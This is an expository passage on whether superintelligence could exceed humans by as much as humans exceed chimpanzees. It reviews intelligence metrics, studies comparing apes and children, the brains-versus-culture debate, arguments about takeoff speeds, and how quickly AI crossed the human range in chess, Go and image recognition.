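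This scale could cover both gaps. A chimpanzee can press buttons for food, a person can press them for money, and a superintelligence could take the same test. A hundredth of a point is also the same amount of expected reward anywhere on the scale. Because AIXI's score is the maximum, the gap between superintelligence and humans has an upper limit. If humans score more than halfway from chimpanzees to AIXI, no machine could score as far above us as we score above chimpanzees.

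Nobody knows where humans are on this scale. Legg and Hutter expect people to do well in extremely simple environments, but wonder whether some learning algorithms might match them in more complex ones, because so much of the brain is specialised for handling human senses. Yampolskiy (2020) argues in *Human ≠ AGI* that an agent that combined the abilities of existing AI systems would already outperform any individual person on average across all possible problems. Few people would have called the AI of 2020 superintelligent, so if he is right, the score doesn't measure what most people mean by superintelligence.

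According to *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019), almost all environments have a complexity above 100 bits, yet an agent's score depends almost entirely on those at or below 100. The weights of all environments add up to no more than 1, and the countless complex ones together get only a tiny share of that total. If a superintelligence were better than people mainly at very complex problems, its score would be barely higher than theirs.

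Kolmogorov complexity also depends on the reference machine, which determines the language the programs are written in. Switching to another machine changes the complexity of an environment by at most the length of a program that translates between the two. That hardly matters for very complex environments, but a translator of only 20 bits can change an environment's weight by a factor of a million. Jan Leike and Hutter showed in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) that an AIXI agent built for one reference machine can get almost the lowest possible score when another machine sets the weights. They also showed that for any policy, meaning a complete rule for how to act, some choice of weights makes that policy the only optimal one. If a chimpanzee's behaviour amounts to such a rule, we could choose weights that give the chimpanzee the highest score.

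These weights would be very contrived. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) repeats Legg and Hutter's suggestion to settle the matter by convention, for example by using the machine with the fewest internal states. Genewein and colleagues, who include Legg and Hutter, suggest that anyone who finds "all computable tasks" too broad could count only tasks of current or future human interest. That would bring the score closer to what people care about, but someone would have to decide which tasks those are, and a strict limit would invalidate many of the proofs that AIXI is optimal. Genewein and colleagues use the score to support the idea that intelligence forms a continuum from human level through superintelligence to AIXI, but they don't use it literally, and it doesn't show how far apart the points on that continuum are.

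### Universal psychometrics

IQ tests work for people because psychologists designed them that way. *Measurements of collective machine intelligence* (2013) explains that animals can't follow the instructions, so researchers who compare species usually reward correct choices with food. *On the universality of cognitive tests* (2013) says that psychologists also often use different tests of the same ability for different subjects. For example, a rat might run a maze, while an adult answers questions about a map. The two sets of scores share a scale only if some subjects can take both tests or the tests have some problems in common.

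The computer scientist José Hernández-Orallo and his colleagues founded universal psychometrics, a field that studies humans, animals and machines by the same principles. *AI Evaluation* (2014) describes the field's subject as the "machine kingdom", which includes every biological, artificial or hybrid system, and groups as well as individuals. The goal is a test that any of them could take. No fixed set of questions could suit both a mouse and a superintelligence, so the test has to adapt, giving harder problems as the test-taker succeeds and easier ones as it fails.

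To choose the next problem, the test needs a measure of difficulty that doesn't depend on how many people get it right. Hernández-Orallo adapted one from the computer scientist Leonid Levin:

difficulty = length of the solution in bits + log₂(number of steps it takes)

To score a solution, add its length in bits to the base-2 logarithm of the number of steps it runs for. A 20-bit solution that runs for 1,024 steps scores 30, because 1,024 is 2 to the power of 10. The difficulty of a problem is the lowest score of any of its solutions. A computer can generate problems from rules it has been given and use those rules to mark the answers, even if no human could solve the problems, so in principle the test has no upper limit.

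The units are bits of difficulty, whereas the AI Futures definition of superintelligence uses the spread among humans. Using bits makes it possible to include a chimpanzee, but the answer depends on the fact that the formula uses the logarithm of the number of steps. A machine that can run a million times as many steps gains only 20 bits. If we counted the steps themselves, its lead would be far larger.

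In 2011 Javier Insa-Cabrera, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues gave a prototype of a universal test to people and to Q-learning, a simple algorithm that learns from rewards, and the two did about equally well. Since people are far more capable than Q-learning at almost everything else, the test must have failed to measure most of the difference between them.

In 2025 Lexin Zhou, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues replaced the single score with 18 scales, each for one ability or kind of knowledge, such as spatial reasoning or understanding other minds. They rated thousands of test questions by how much they demand on each scale. A system's ability on a scale is the level of demand at which it succeeds half the time. The scales start at 0 and have no fixed maximum, and some could also rate puzzles given to chimpanzees. But written descriptions define the levels, so the step from level 1 to level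 2 may not be as large as the step from 4 to 5.

Testers may also overrate machines because the machines can talk. *Machine Psychometrics* (2026) points out that AI systems can explain, apologise and describe their own limits in fluent language, although their memory, bodies and motives are nothing like ours. Testers have long faced the opposite risk with animals, which they may underrate because animals can't speak.

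### A score that stops at the educated adult

In *A Definition of AGI* (2025), Hendrycks, Song and colleagues define artificial general intelligence as AI that matches a well-educated adult. They divide human cognition into ten areas, including mathematics, reasoning, working memory and speed, and give each 10 percent of the total score. OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, scored 27 percent, and GPT-5, released in 2025, scored 57 percent.

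A chimpanzee might score a few points on tasks such as reacting quickly to a signal, but it would get none for general knowledge, reading and writing, or mathematics. One question, for example, is which molecule is the final electron acceptor in the electron transport chain. The score stops at 100 percent, so a superintelligence could do no better than a system that just matches the educated adult. On this scale, the human–ape gap would be nearly 100 points and the gap between superintelligence and humans would be zero. The second gap would be zero only because Hendrycks and colleagues designed the scale to show how far AI is from human level, and it can't measure anything beyond that.

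A point doesn't represent the same amount of ability in every area either. GPT-5 scored six points higher than GPT-4 in both mathematics and processing sound, but there is no reason to think its ability improved equally in the two. Both models scored zero for storing new long-term memories.

### Epoch's index of AI capabilities

A benchmark is a standard set of test questions for AI. Each one soon becomes too easy for the best models, so researchers who want to follow progress over many years need to link several. The research group Epoch does this in its Capabilities Index. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method, which resembles the item response theory that psychologists use for human exams. They assume that a model's score depends on how its capability compares with the benchmark's difficulty:

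score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−*α*(*C* − *D*)))

*C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, and *α* determines how sharply scores rise as capability increases. If *C* equals *D*, the model scores 50 percent. With an *α* of 2, a model one unit above the benchmark's difficulty scores 88 percent, and a model two units above scores 98 percent.

Ho and colleagues fitted *C*, *D* and *α* to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. No model had taken every test, but the tests overlapped enough to link the models, just as we can compare two runners who never met if both have raced against a third. On the resulting scale, GPT-4 has a capability of 1.6 and GPT-5 about 2.65. The zero point, set at the difficulty of a fairly easy benchmark called WinoGrande, is arbitrary, and so is the size of the unit. *The Price of Intelligence* (2026), which uses a similar method to track the price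 of AI services, notes the same about its own scale. Changing the zero point or the unit would not change which of two differences is larger.

This is therefore an interval scale only if the assumed curve is right. Ho and colleagues also tried a straight line that stops at 0 and 100 percent, and it fitted the scores about equally well. The two shapes imply different distances between models when scores are very high or very low, and the data don't show which is correct. Ho and colleagues accept that no single number can fully describe a model. Anthropic's Claude models, for example, did better than predicted on a programming benchmark and worse on one that involves images.

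A chimpanzee would do no better than chance on any of these tests. We could then conclude that its capability is very low, but not how low, since every sufficiently low number would fit. Likewise, if a system answers every question correctly, every sufficiently high number fits. Even before that, the scale is least reliable for the hardest benchmarks. Ho and colleagues think their method probably overestimates how difficult these are, because so few models do well on them. Researchers can add harder questions only as long as somebody can write them and check the answers.

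### METR's time horizon

The research organisation METR measures AI models by the length of the tasks they can complete. Its researchers time skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and give the same tasks to a model. The model's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, at which it has a 50% chance of success. A model with a two-hour horizon has a 50% chance of completing a task that takes a skilled person two hours, even if the model takes only five minutes.

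Minutes are equal units with a true zero, but they are units of human labour, and an extra hour may represent very different amounts of ability at different points. Ho and colleagues found that a model's horizon is closely related to its capability *C* on their scale:

time horizon in minutes ≈ e^(3.69*C* − 4.58)

By this formula, each extra unit of capability multiplies the horizon by 40. Ho and colleagues estimate that capability rose by 0.6 units from GPT-3 to GPT-4 and by about one unit from GPT-4 to GPT-5, so the second gap is a little over one and a half times the first. The formula gives the three models horizons of about 0.4, 4 and 156 minutes, which makes the second gap about 40 times the first. Yet many people were less impressed by the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 than by the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4. These are all models of the same kind that took similar tests, although the estimate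 for GPT-3 rests on little data. If we can't agree which of these gaps is larger, or by how much, we are unlikely to agree on how the gap between chimpanzees and humans compares with the gap between humans and superintelligence.

METR's scale also has an upper limit. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026), METR calls measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. It could add longer tasks, but paying skilled people to spend months on each would be expensive. A task that no person could ever complete has no human working time, so no time horizon could include it. We would have the same problem if we measured human abilities by how long tasks take chimpanzees. A chimpanzee might crack a pile of nuts in ten minutes, but it could never write a letter.

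### Kelly's objection that intelligence has no single dimension

These difficulties might arise because intelligence is many kinds of thinking rather than one quantity, as Kelly (2017) argues in *The AI Cargo Cult*. He concludes that the phrase "smarter than humans" is meaningless. He asks how anyone would rank a parrot, a dolphin, an octopus and a gorilla by intelligence, and writes that a squirrel can remember where it buried thousands of acorns, which no human could do. He compares the idea of a ladder of intelligence to the old idea of a ladder of evolution, which is wrong because every living species has been evolving for equally long. He expects future machines to differ from us rather than rank above us.

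A single score has some justification among people, because those who do well on one kind of mental task tend to do well on others. The psychologist Charles Spearman called the common factor *g*, for general intelligence. AI models show a similar pattern. On benchmarks with more than 40 results, the single number that Ho and colleagues assign to each model explains on average about 81 percent of the variation in scores. But we can't infer from a pattern among people or AI models that the same factor separates people from squirrels, so Kelly's point about animals still stands.

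Kelly is less convincing about superintelligence. If one mind is better than another at everything, it ranks higher however we weight the abilities, and a superintelligence is by definition better than people at virtually everything. Kelly doubts that such a machine is possible, because engineers always face trade-offs and a general-purpose device can't match specialised ones. But a superintelligence only needs to beat people, not the best specialised machines, and it could use specialised programs when they work better.

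The size of the AI's lead does depend on the weight given to each ability. As a made-up example, suppose we could score two abilities from 0 to 100 in equal units.

| | Chimpanzee | Human | Machine | Human's lead | Machine's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 10 | 60 | 90 | 50 | 30 |
| Short-term memory | 50 | 50 | 100 | 0 | 50 |
| Average, with 80 percent of the weight on reasoning | 18 | 58 | 92 | 40 | 34 |
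| Average, with equal weights | 30 | 55 | 95 | 25 | 40 |

A mathematics department might choose the first set of weights, and an air traffic control centre might choose the second. Each would get a definite answer for its own purpose, so a profile of many abilities can still support a comparison. But the two answers would be opposite, and neither would be the true size of the gap. Whether a superintelligence would be further above us than we are above apes therefore depends on the purpose of the comparison.

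### How many of one could replace the other

Another approach is to ask how many chimpanzees would be needed to do the work of one person, and how many people would be needed to do the work of one superintelligence, instead of using a common score. The DeepMind definition of superintelligence already uses this approach.

A few chimpanzees might replace one person at picking fruit, but no number of them could do long division. The number of people needed to replace a machine also varies by task. Before electronic computers, large but finite teams of people did calculations by hand that a pocket calculator could now do in a moment. If a finite number of people could replace a machine at every task, the human–ape gap would be larger by this measure.

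Some tasks can't be divided among many people, though. In 1999 Garry Kasparov, then the world chess champion, won an online game against more than 50,000 people who voted on their moves. A chess program that beats Kasparov would presumably also beat any number of weaker players voting together. So even between two humans there may be a gap that adding more people can't close, but nobody would compare Kasparov's advantage over those voters to the advantage humans have over apes.

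### Win rates

Elo ratings turn wins and losses into an interval scale, if we accept the formula behind them. They can measure a gap only if the weaker side sometimes wins. If it loses all *n* contests, we can say only, with 95 percent confidence, that its true chance of winning is below about 3/*n*. After 300 straight losses, that means a chance below about 1 percent and a lead of at least about 800 Elo points. After 3,000, the lead is at least about 1,200, so this minimum grows with the number of games even if neither player changes.

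A beginner will never beat Magnus Carlsen, but the gap between them can be measured through a chain of players at every level in between. Weakened versions of chess programs could extend that chain from Carlsen to the strongest machine. It can't be extended down to chimpanzees, because they can't learn chess.

Apes can learn much simpler games, and young children could perhaps link their scores to those of human adults. But these games may be too simple to separate strong players, or may reward something other than general ability. In 2014 Christopher Martin and colleagues reported that pairs of chimpanzees playing a two-choice guessing game on touch screens came closer to the mathematically ideal strategy than people did. A scale based on that game would place chimpanzees above humans.

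### Tasks that one mind can learn and another never can

The last measure is closest to what people seem to mean by a gap like the one between humans and apes. We could count the tasks that people can learn but chimpanzees never can, and compare that number with the number of tasks that a superintelligence could learn but people never can.

Yampolskiy argues that the second group isn't empty. Software can already recover a password from the sound of typing, or estimate someone's age and sex from a photograph of the retina. He also quotes a thought experiment by the AI researcher Yann LeCun, in which a surgeon cuts a baby's optic nerve and reconnects its million fibres in a random order. LeCun thinks the child would never learn to see properly, because the brain relies on neighbouring fibres carrying neighbouring parts of the image. The scrambling wouldn't affect a learning system that didn't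 rely on this.

It is hard to prove that nobody could ever learn something, so Yampolskiy suggests estimating how long the learning would take and comparing that with a very long human life of 120 years. Someone who read 250 words a minute for 16 hours a day would read about 10.5 billion words in that time. If a task required learning from a trillion words, the reading would take more than 11,000 years. But this shows only that a person couldn't learn the task that way, since another method might need far less reading.

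Yampolskiy also notes that humans can't do everything that animals can, so we would have to subtract the tasks that favour the chimpanzee. The count depends on how we divide the tasks. Multiplying 317 by 913 could count as one task, as part of a larger task called arithmetic, or as one of infinitely many multiplications. Ho and colleagues' index has a similar problem. If someone splits a benchmark into two similar halves, it counts almost twice as much, although the questions are the same.

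A more basic disagreement is about what help people may have when they are compared with a machine. Yampolskiy counts only what people can do without computers. By that measure, a superintelligence could have many abilities that no human could ever acquire, and the gap might resemble the one between humans and apes. But if Deutsch is right that people with enough added memory and speed could understand anything a machine could, a superintelligence would understand nothing that is permanently beyond people, whereas people understand a great many things that chimpanzees never will.

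## How much of the human–ape gap lies in brains and how much in culture

People learn from other people most of what chimpanzees can never understand. If humans are ahead mainly because individual humans have better brains, a still better mind could open another gap of the same kind. But if they are ahead mainly because of cumulative culture, a machine with a better mind would start from the culture humans already have, and could pull ahead only by using it better or adding to it.

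### Toddlers and apes on the same tests

Young children help separate the two explanations because they have human brains but have absorbed little human culture. In *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition* (2007), Herrmann, Call, Tomasello and colleagues gave the same 16 tasks to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 German children aged two and a half. The apes lived in sanctuaries and a care centre in Africa and Indonesia. The children had been talking for about a year but were years away from school.

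The physical tasks tested understanding of space, quantities and causes. For example, the experimenter hid a reward under one of three cups and swapped the cups around, or shook two cups, of which only the one containing food rattled. In the social tasks, the children and apes had to copy a solution to a problem, use someone's pointing or gaze to find a reward, or work out what someone was trying to do.

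The children should have led by about the same amount on both kinds of task if humans simply have more general intelligence, but mainly on the social tasks if humans are specially equipped to learn from one another.

| Share of correct responses | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| **All physical tasks** | 68% | 68% | 59% |
| Space | 71% | 71% | 60% |
| Quantities | 67% | 68% | 63% |
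| Causes | 65% | 66% | 55% |
| **All social tasks** | 74% | 36% | 33% |
| Copying a solution | 86% | 10% | 7% |
| Communication | 72% | 57% | 55% |
| Understanding other minds | 65% | 40% | 36% |

Herrmann and colleagues concluded that humans have evolved special social skills, which let children learn what their group knows and so develop the rest of human intelligence. They think a child who grew up outside any human culture would acquire few distinctively human mental skills.

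The result is less clear than the averages suggest, because they depend heavily on two tasks. The tie on physical tasks depends on one trial, in which 74 percent of chimpanzees but only 23 percent of children used a stick to reach a reward. The children did better on the other three causal tasks. Without that trial, they would have averaged about 73 percent on physical tasks, against 67 percent for the chimpanzees. About two thirds of the children's lead over chimpanzees on social tasks comes from the task of copying a solution, which had only three trials. Herrmann and colleagues accept that humans might instead specialise in understanding hidden causes in general, since other people's thoughts are one kind of hidden cause.

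The age difference is a bigger problem, because the chimpanzees were ten years old on average and the children were toddlers. A toddler who already equals a chimpanzee of that age at physical reasoning still has most of her mental growth ahead of her, and the experiment can't show how much of that growth comes from a maturing brain and how much from conversation and school. The equal scores support the cultural explanation only if most of that growth comes from culture.

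### Doubts about the tests

Monkeys do about as well as apes on much of this battery, which suggests that it misses important differences between species. Schmitt, Pankau and Fischer (2012), in *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery*, tested 13 long-tailed macaques and five baboons, whose brains are much smaller than a chimpanzee's. Chimpanzees outscored the macaques on space and causes, but their lead on causes disappeared when the researchers left out the stick task. The macaques outscored both apes on understanding other minds, perhaps because they readily followed the experimenter's gaze, which an animal can do without understanding minds. *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills* reports a similar match for ravens.

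Brain size may matter less among these animals than most people assume. But Schmitt and colleagues also suggest that some tasks were too hard, and others too easy, to reveal differences between monkeys and apes. If so, the tie between children and chimpanzees on physical tasks may also have hidden a real difference.

Other critics think the social tests were unfair to the apes. *The mismeasure of ape social cognition* (Leavens, Bard and Hopkins, 2017) reviewed nine studies that compared apes with children, including the one by Herrmann and colleagues. The children had spent their lives among people who point at things and look at what they are talking about, while most of the apes had grown up in institutions. The studies also recruited and tested the two groups differently, and the apes were usually much older than the children.

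Just one of these differences can change the result. In one of the studies, about half of the one-year-olds pointed at toys less than two metres away that they couldn't reach, but none of ten apes gestured at food six metres away without first moving closer. The researchers took this as evidence of a uniquely human ability. When Leavens and colleagues offered food to 166 chimpanzees at about the distance used with the children, roughly half gestured from where they were.

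Leavens and colleagues also object that researchers test apes in cages. *Testing dogs in ape-like conditions* describes an earlier experiment in which dogs behind a barrier did significantly worse than dogs without one. But barriers explain less of the result from Herrmann and colleagues, because the children they tested also sat behind a plastic window for most tasks.

The more serious objection concerns the apes' upbringing. In 2011 Jamie Russell and colleagues gave similar tests to apes that had grown up communicating closely with people. These apes did better than other captive apes, particularly at communication, and scored much like the children in the 2007 experiment. Much of the difference in social skills between apes and two-and-a-half-year-old children may therefore come from experience.

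### Ayumu's memory for numbers

In 2007 Sana Inoue and Tetsuro Matsuzawa reported that a young chimpanzee named Ayumu had beaten university students at a memory test. Five numerals appeared briefly on a touch screen before white squares covered them, and the player had to touch the squares in the order of the numerals they hid. Ayumu was right about 80 percent of the time whether he saw the numerals for 0.65 seconds or 0.21 seconds. The students did about as well as Ayumu with the longer time but fell to about 40 percent with the shorter one.

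Ayumu had practised far more than the students. In 2009 Alan Silberberg and David Kearns gave two people extensive practice and found that they matched his accuracy. Peter Cook and Margaret Wilson reported in 2010 that people with enough practice could match or outperform Ayumu. So the evidence doesn't show that chimpanzees have better working memories than humans.

People still cite the result in arguments for culture. In the online discussion *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals*, a commenter summarizing the anthropologist Joseph Henrich's book *The Secret of Our Success* lists chimpanzees' better working memory "in some cases" among the evidence that humans' advantage isn't raw intelligence. The argument would work even if chimpanzees only matched humans, since a brain three times as large might be expected to give humans an advantage at everything. But remembering where five numerals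 were is a very narrow skill, and performance on it is weak evidence about reasoning or planning.

### Apes that grew up among people

Apes raised in human homes don't grow up to be much like people, which is evidence that culture isn't all that separates humans from apes. According to *The Evolution of Intelligence* (2013), the evidence fits the psychologist David Premack's 1988 rule of thumb that apes can normally reach the level of a child of three and a half, but not beyond.

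In one test behind this comparison, the player chooses between two piles of sweets and receives the other one. Chimpanzees that had learned number symbols could pick the smaller number to get the larger pile, but they kept reaching for the larger pile when they saw real food. Three-year-olds struggle much as the chimpanzees did, and children usually solve the problem between the ages of three and three and a half. The comparison between chimpanzees and young children is rough, since a chimpanzee can survive in a forest where a small child couldn't.

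Researchers have taught several apes the beginnings of language. The chimpanzee Washoe learned about 130 signs. Her adopted son Loulis picked up about 50 from her and other chimpanzees, while the researchers avoided signing in front of him. Kanzi, a bonobo who grew up among people and communicated with symbols on a keyboard, did even better at understanding speech. In 1993 Sue Savage-Rumbaugh and colleagues reported that he had correctly carried out about 72 percent of 660 spoken requests, compared with 66 percent for a two-year-old girl. But Kanzi, who lived to 44, never told stories or asked why things happen, as children soon do.

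Kalan and Tennie (2026), in *Brokering peace in the ape (culture) wars*, report that growing up with people usually improves apes' social learning, and that training apes to imitate changed the structure of their brains. Tests of sanctuary apes may therefore underestimate what apes could do. But even the most successful apes have learned only a small part of the culture around them.

Few deaf children in Nicaragua shared a language with anyone until new schools brought them together in the late 1970s. There they created their own sign language, and younger pupils made its grammar richer. Apes surrounded by language, in contrast, learned only the basics. This is strong evidence that human brains contribute something that exposure to culture can't give an ape.

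One commenter in *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals* claims instead that humans and chimpanzees have virtually the same individual intelligence, because a child who grows up without human contact behaves no more intelligently than a chimpanzee. Such children have usually suffered severe neglect, so they are poor evidence of what a healthy human brain can do by itself. Apes that had human company still fell far behind humans, which also counts against the claim.

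### The case for culture

Tomasello (2007) argues that human thinking is distinguished by the ability to learn through other people and work with them, "not more individual brainpower". Kalan and Tennie say researchers now largely agree that all great apes have cultures. They still disagree about how human culture differs. One likely difference is teaching. *Postnatal dependency as the foundation of social learning in humans* finds little evidence that apes teach explicitly, since adults mostly just let the young watch. However, Kalan and Tennie cite some cases in which chimpanzees helped learners to their own detriment.

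Henrich's best evidence comes from people who lost part of their culture. In the 1820s an epidemic killed many of the most experienced Polar Inuit in north-western Greenland, and the survivors no longer knew how to make kayaks or bows. They recovered these skills only in the 1860s, when other Inuit arrived and taught them. The group could do much less for about forty years, even though their brains hadn't changed.

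Cases like this show that humans achieve far less without the right culture. Everyone involved had a human brain, though, so these cases can't show how much more a being with a better brain would achieve with that culture.

A small difference between individuals could also produce a large difference in culture. *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, an online essay, cites research by Hannah Lewis and Kevin Laland on how accurately animals copy one another. Suppose a skill passes from one learner to the next, and each has a probability *p* of copying it correctly. On average, the chain reaches its first failure after:

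number of learners = 1 ÷ (1 − *p*)

The average is 10 learners if *p* is 90 percent, 20 if it is 95 percent, and 100 if it is 99 percent. Slightly better imitation can therefore make a skill last twice as long, which gives others much more time to improve it. Skills are less easily lost in real groups than in this chain, because many learners can copy the same expert.

Brains and culture therefore depend on each other, and neither does much alone.

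| | Without human culture | With human culture |
|---|---|---|
| Ape brain | Simple tools and local traditions | About the level of a child of three and a half |
| Human brain | Few distinctively human skills, according to Herrmann and colleagues | Science and technology |

The gap can't be divided into a percentage from brains and a percentage from culture, just as a rectangle's area can't be divided between its width and its height. We can still ask how much more a better mind could do with the culture people already have, but we can't learn the answer from apes, because no ape has a better mind than ours.

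### Christiano's argument about chimpanzees

Some writers infer from the human–ape gap that a small improvement in a mind can make it vastly more capable. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano disputes this inference in *Takeoff speeds* (2018). He argues that chimpanzees evolved to survive and reproduce as chimpanzees, not to be good at technology, science or accumulating culture. A few simple changes might therefore have made them much better at these skills, which had never mattered before.

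If engineers who had designed a car only to save fuel started to care about speed, a few cheap changes might make it far faster. Equally cheap changes wouldn't necessarily do the same for a racing car. Similarly, if evolution started to favor usefulness only recently, the human–ape gap in usefulness may be much larger than the gap in underlying ability. Christiano expects AI to improve more steadily because developers have been trying to make it useful all along.

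He adds that evolution acts on individuals, who may gain little from passing on what they know, even if their group gains a great deal. *Continuing the takeoffs debate* considers this plausible but points out that animals have evolved other kinds of altruism, often by helping relatives first, and culture could have spread in the same way. The essay suggests that chimpanzees may instead have so little culture because it isn't very useful until a species can already think and copy well, or because the skills it requires are too complex for them to evolve. In either case, one more improvement to an already capable mind could suddenly matter a lot, and the same might be true of AI.

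In an online chat about the argument (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021), Yudkowsky replied that chimpanzees are useless for technology because their minds aren't general enough. Evolution selected human brains for tasks such as chipping stone axes and outwitting other people, yet these brains can also design nuclear power stations. Since evolution can add only a limited number of genes in a few million years, he concluded that a fairly small change to an ape's brain must have improved its abilities in many subjects at once.

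Yudkowsky is right that the breadth of human abilities needs explaining, and Christiano's argument doesn't fully explain it. People can do nuclear physics, although evolution never selected anyone for it. But culture may account for much of this breadth, since no individual could have worked out nuclear physics from scratch. Even if Yudkowsky is entirely right that a change in brains produced it, that doesn't show that another such change is possible above the human level.

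*Continuing the takeoffs debate* also questions whether developers differ from evolution as much as Christiano assumes. They might overlook a simple improvement for years, as many AI researchers neglected neural networks after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert criticized an early type in their 1969 book *Perceptrons*. Developers also rely on automatic training, and they may train AI on whatever is easiest to measure, hoping it also gets better at other things. In that case, an ability they weren't aiming for could still improve abruptly.

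Christiano's argument is mainly about how suddenly AI will improve, not how far. If he is right, the human–ape gap is a poor reason to expect another sudden leap, but steady progress could still take machines as far above people as people are above apes.

### Predictions for a machine that starts with human culture

Quintin Pope, in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, argues that humanity's rapid rise is not evidence that AI will make a similar leap. One reason to agree with him is that much of that rise came from keeping what earlier generations had learned. Our ancestors spent millions of years with very little culture, but a language model trained on the internet learns from human writing from the start, so it already has that advantage.

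If individual brains account for most of the human–ape gap, human culture should not prevent a similar gap between superintelligent AI and humans. A better mind would learn more from the same books, just as a child learns more than an ape raised in the same house. Soon after a machine surpassed the best people, it should start to make discoveries that no person could have made, even if it worked alone.

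If culture accounts for most of the gap, a machine should improve quickly while it is absorbing human knowledge, then more slowly once it has to discover things for itself. A commenter in *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals* doubts that a language model could have done much in 1950, even with today's computers and methods, because it would have had no internet to learn from. On this view, a machine that had learned everything people know might at first be only slightly ahead of humanity as a whole.

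A superintelligent AI could still be far ahead of any one person. Nobody can read more than a tiny part of what people have written, so a machine that had learned most of it could combine ideas from fields that no human expert knows together. That lead would come from absorbing more culture and wouldn't require a deeper kind of understanding.

Because machines can copy what they have learned directly into one another, they could also build up their own culture much faster than people do. Vinding is probably right that going from no cumulative culture to some is a step nobody can take twice, but a culture that grows faster could still become far more advanced than ours.

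If brains and culture multiply each other's effects, even a modest improvement in individual minds could eventually produce a very large gap, because each machine would learn a little more from the others and add a little more for them to learn. Comparing one machine with one person early on would then underestimate how far apart their societies might later become.

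## What AI's passage through the human range shows

On several tasks, machines have gone from worse than almost any adult to better than everyone alive. This often took decades, which is longer than we might expect if the human range is a thin slice of possible intelligence, as Yudkowsky's diagram of the village idiot and Einstein suggests.

### Yudkowsky's diagram

Yudkowsky presented the diagram in *My Childhood Role Model* (2008). He writes that we picture intelligence as a line from the "village idiot" to Einstein because we deal socially only with other people. He instead draws a line with a mouse, a chimpanzee, the village idiot and Einstein close together near the left end, and extends it far to the right.

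Yudkowsky bases this on differences in brain design. Einstein and the village idiot both have a prefrontal cortex, a hippocampus and a cerebellum, and perhaps only minor genetic differences separate them. He thinks a chimpanzee's brain design is much further from either of theirs. He also thinks the human brain is badly suited to science because it evolved for hunting and for arguing over who gets the meat. For example, people struggle to multiply two three-digit numbers without paper.

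When Yudkowsky showed the diagram at a conference in 2006, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter objected that Einstein "should be way off on the right". Yudkowsky was speechless, because he expected planet-sized computers there. He admits this picture came from science fiction and that generalising from fiction is a fallacy.

It is hard to say who was right, because the line has no units. AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence* distinguishes a mind's performance from the effort needed to build it. If the line measures performance, Hofstadter has a good case. William Shockley found in 1957 that the top researchers in a laboratory were often at least ten times as productive as the least productive. In one year of the Putnam, a mathematics competition for university students, a third of the entrants scored zero and someone scored 100. AI Impacts concludes that the human range is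 large relative to the space below it, but doesn't discuss the space above it.

But small differences in ability can produce large differences in output. If research takes eight skills whose effects multiply, someone who is a third better at each will produce ten times as much. *Rapid capability gain around supergenius level seems probable* argues that Einstein was only a bit better than other leading physicists at seeing deep connections, yet achieved much more.

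Yudkowsky's list of shared brain parts is weak evidence for his view that humans are all close together on the scale of intelligence. A mouse also has a hippocampus and a cerebellum, so the same reasoning could place it close to Einstein on that scale.

### Why a narrow range need not mean a quick crossing

People have used the diagram to argue both that the human range is small compared with what is possible and that AI would cross it quickly. In *Two explanations for variation in human abilities*, Matthew Barnett explains how they infer the second claim from the first. Slow progress from the village idiot to Einstein would give people plenty of time to see powerful AI coming, but if the two are almost side by side, AI would probably "swoosh right past human level".

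This conclusion also depends on how fast AI is improving. If AI, improving at a steady pace, would take 1,000 years to go from the level of a mouse to that of the best possible mind, it would spend ten years in the human range even if that range were only 1 percent of the distance.

The similarity of human brains doesn't make it likely that AI will cross the human range quickly either. Grace (2015), in *Making or breaking a thinking machine*, compares people to a yard full of rocket cars that look alike but have very different top speeds. A slow rocket car may just have a broken fuel tank, which takes an afternoon to fix because nearly all the design work is already done. A home-made car that can't yet match the slowest rocket car lacks that design, so the similarity of the rocket cars doesn't suggest that it will soon catch up with the fastest.

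Harmful mutations may damage human brains in a similar way. New ones appear in every generation and natural selection removes them only gradually, so people would differ in intelligence even if a better brain were very hard to design. Grace adds that a dead brain can closely resemble a living one but has no intelligence, and AI did not quickly go from having none to surpassing living people.

One reader objected that dead brains lack the most important thing, electrical activity. Grace agreed and said this was her point, that brains that look alike can differ in ways that matter. The same reader asked whether computers might quickly become better versions of a single design. Grace thought this unlikely, because researchers with a good design would be unlikely to build only broken versions of it.

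Her argument undermines the inference that AI will move through the human range quickly because human brains are similar. It doesn't show that the range is wide or that progress must be slow.

### Games, images and medicine

AI Impacts has estimated how long AI took to cross all or part of the human range on several tasks, of which chess took the longest. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) estimates that the first complete chess program played at about beginner level in 1957 and that programs overtook the highest human rating in 2006. The starting date is uncertain because the early ratings have no clear source. Deep Blue beat Kasparov in 1997, but winning one match didn't prove that it was the stronger player overall.

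By these figures, chess programs gained about 43 rating points a year while crossing the human range and about 47 a year over the next 14 years. This rough comparison gives no sign that progress sped up or slowed down once programs passed the best human.

AI took about 38 years to cross the human range in draughts (checkers), according to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts*. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft* (2020) gives about 21 years for StarCraft, a computer war game.

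How long Go programs took to cross the human range depends heavily on where the range starts. *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Grace, 2020) estimates that they needed more than 30 years to get from beginner level to beyond the best human. But AlphaGo took only 19 months to get from its first win against a professional in an even game, in October 2015, to beating the world's top-ranked player in May 2017.

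AI crossed the human range much faster in image recognition. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020) looked at a test that allows five guesses at what a picture shows. Five untrained people had a median error rate of 19 percent, and the better of two people who had practised got 5.1 percent wrong. The best programs had error rates of 28.2 percent in 2010, 15.3 percent in 2012 and 4.5 percent in 2015, so they went from the untrained level to the trained one in three years. However, hardly anyone practises this task, and a talented person with years of training might have done much better than 5.1 percent.

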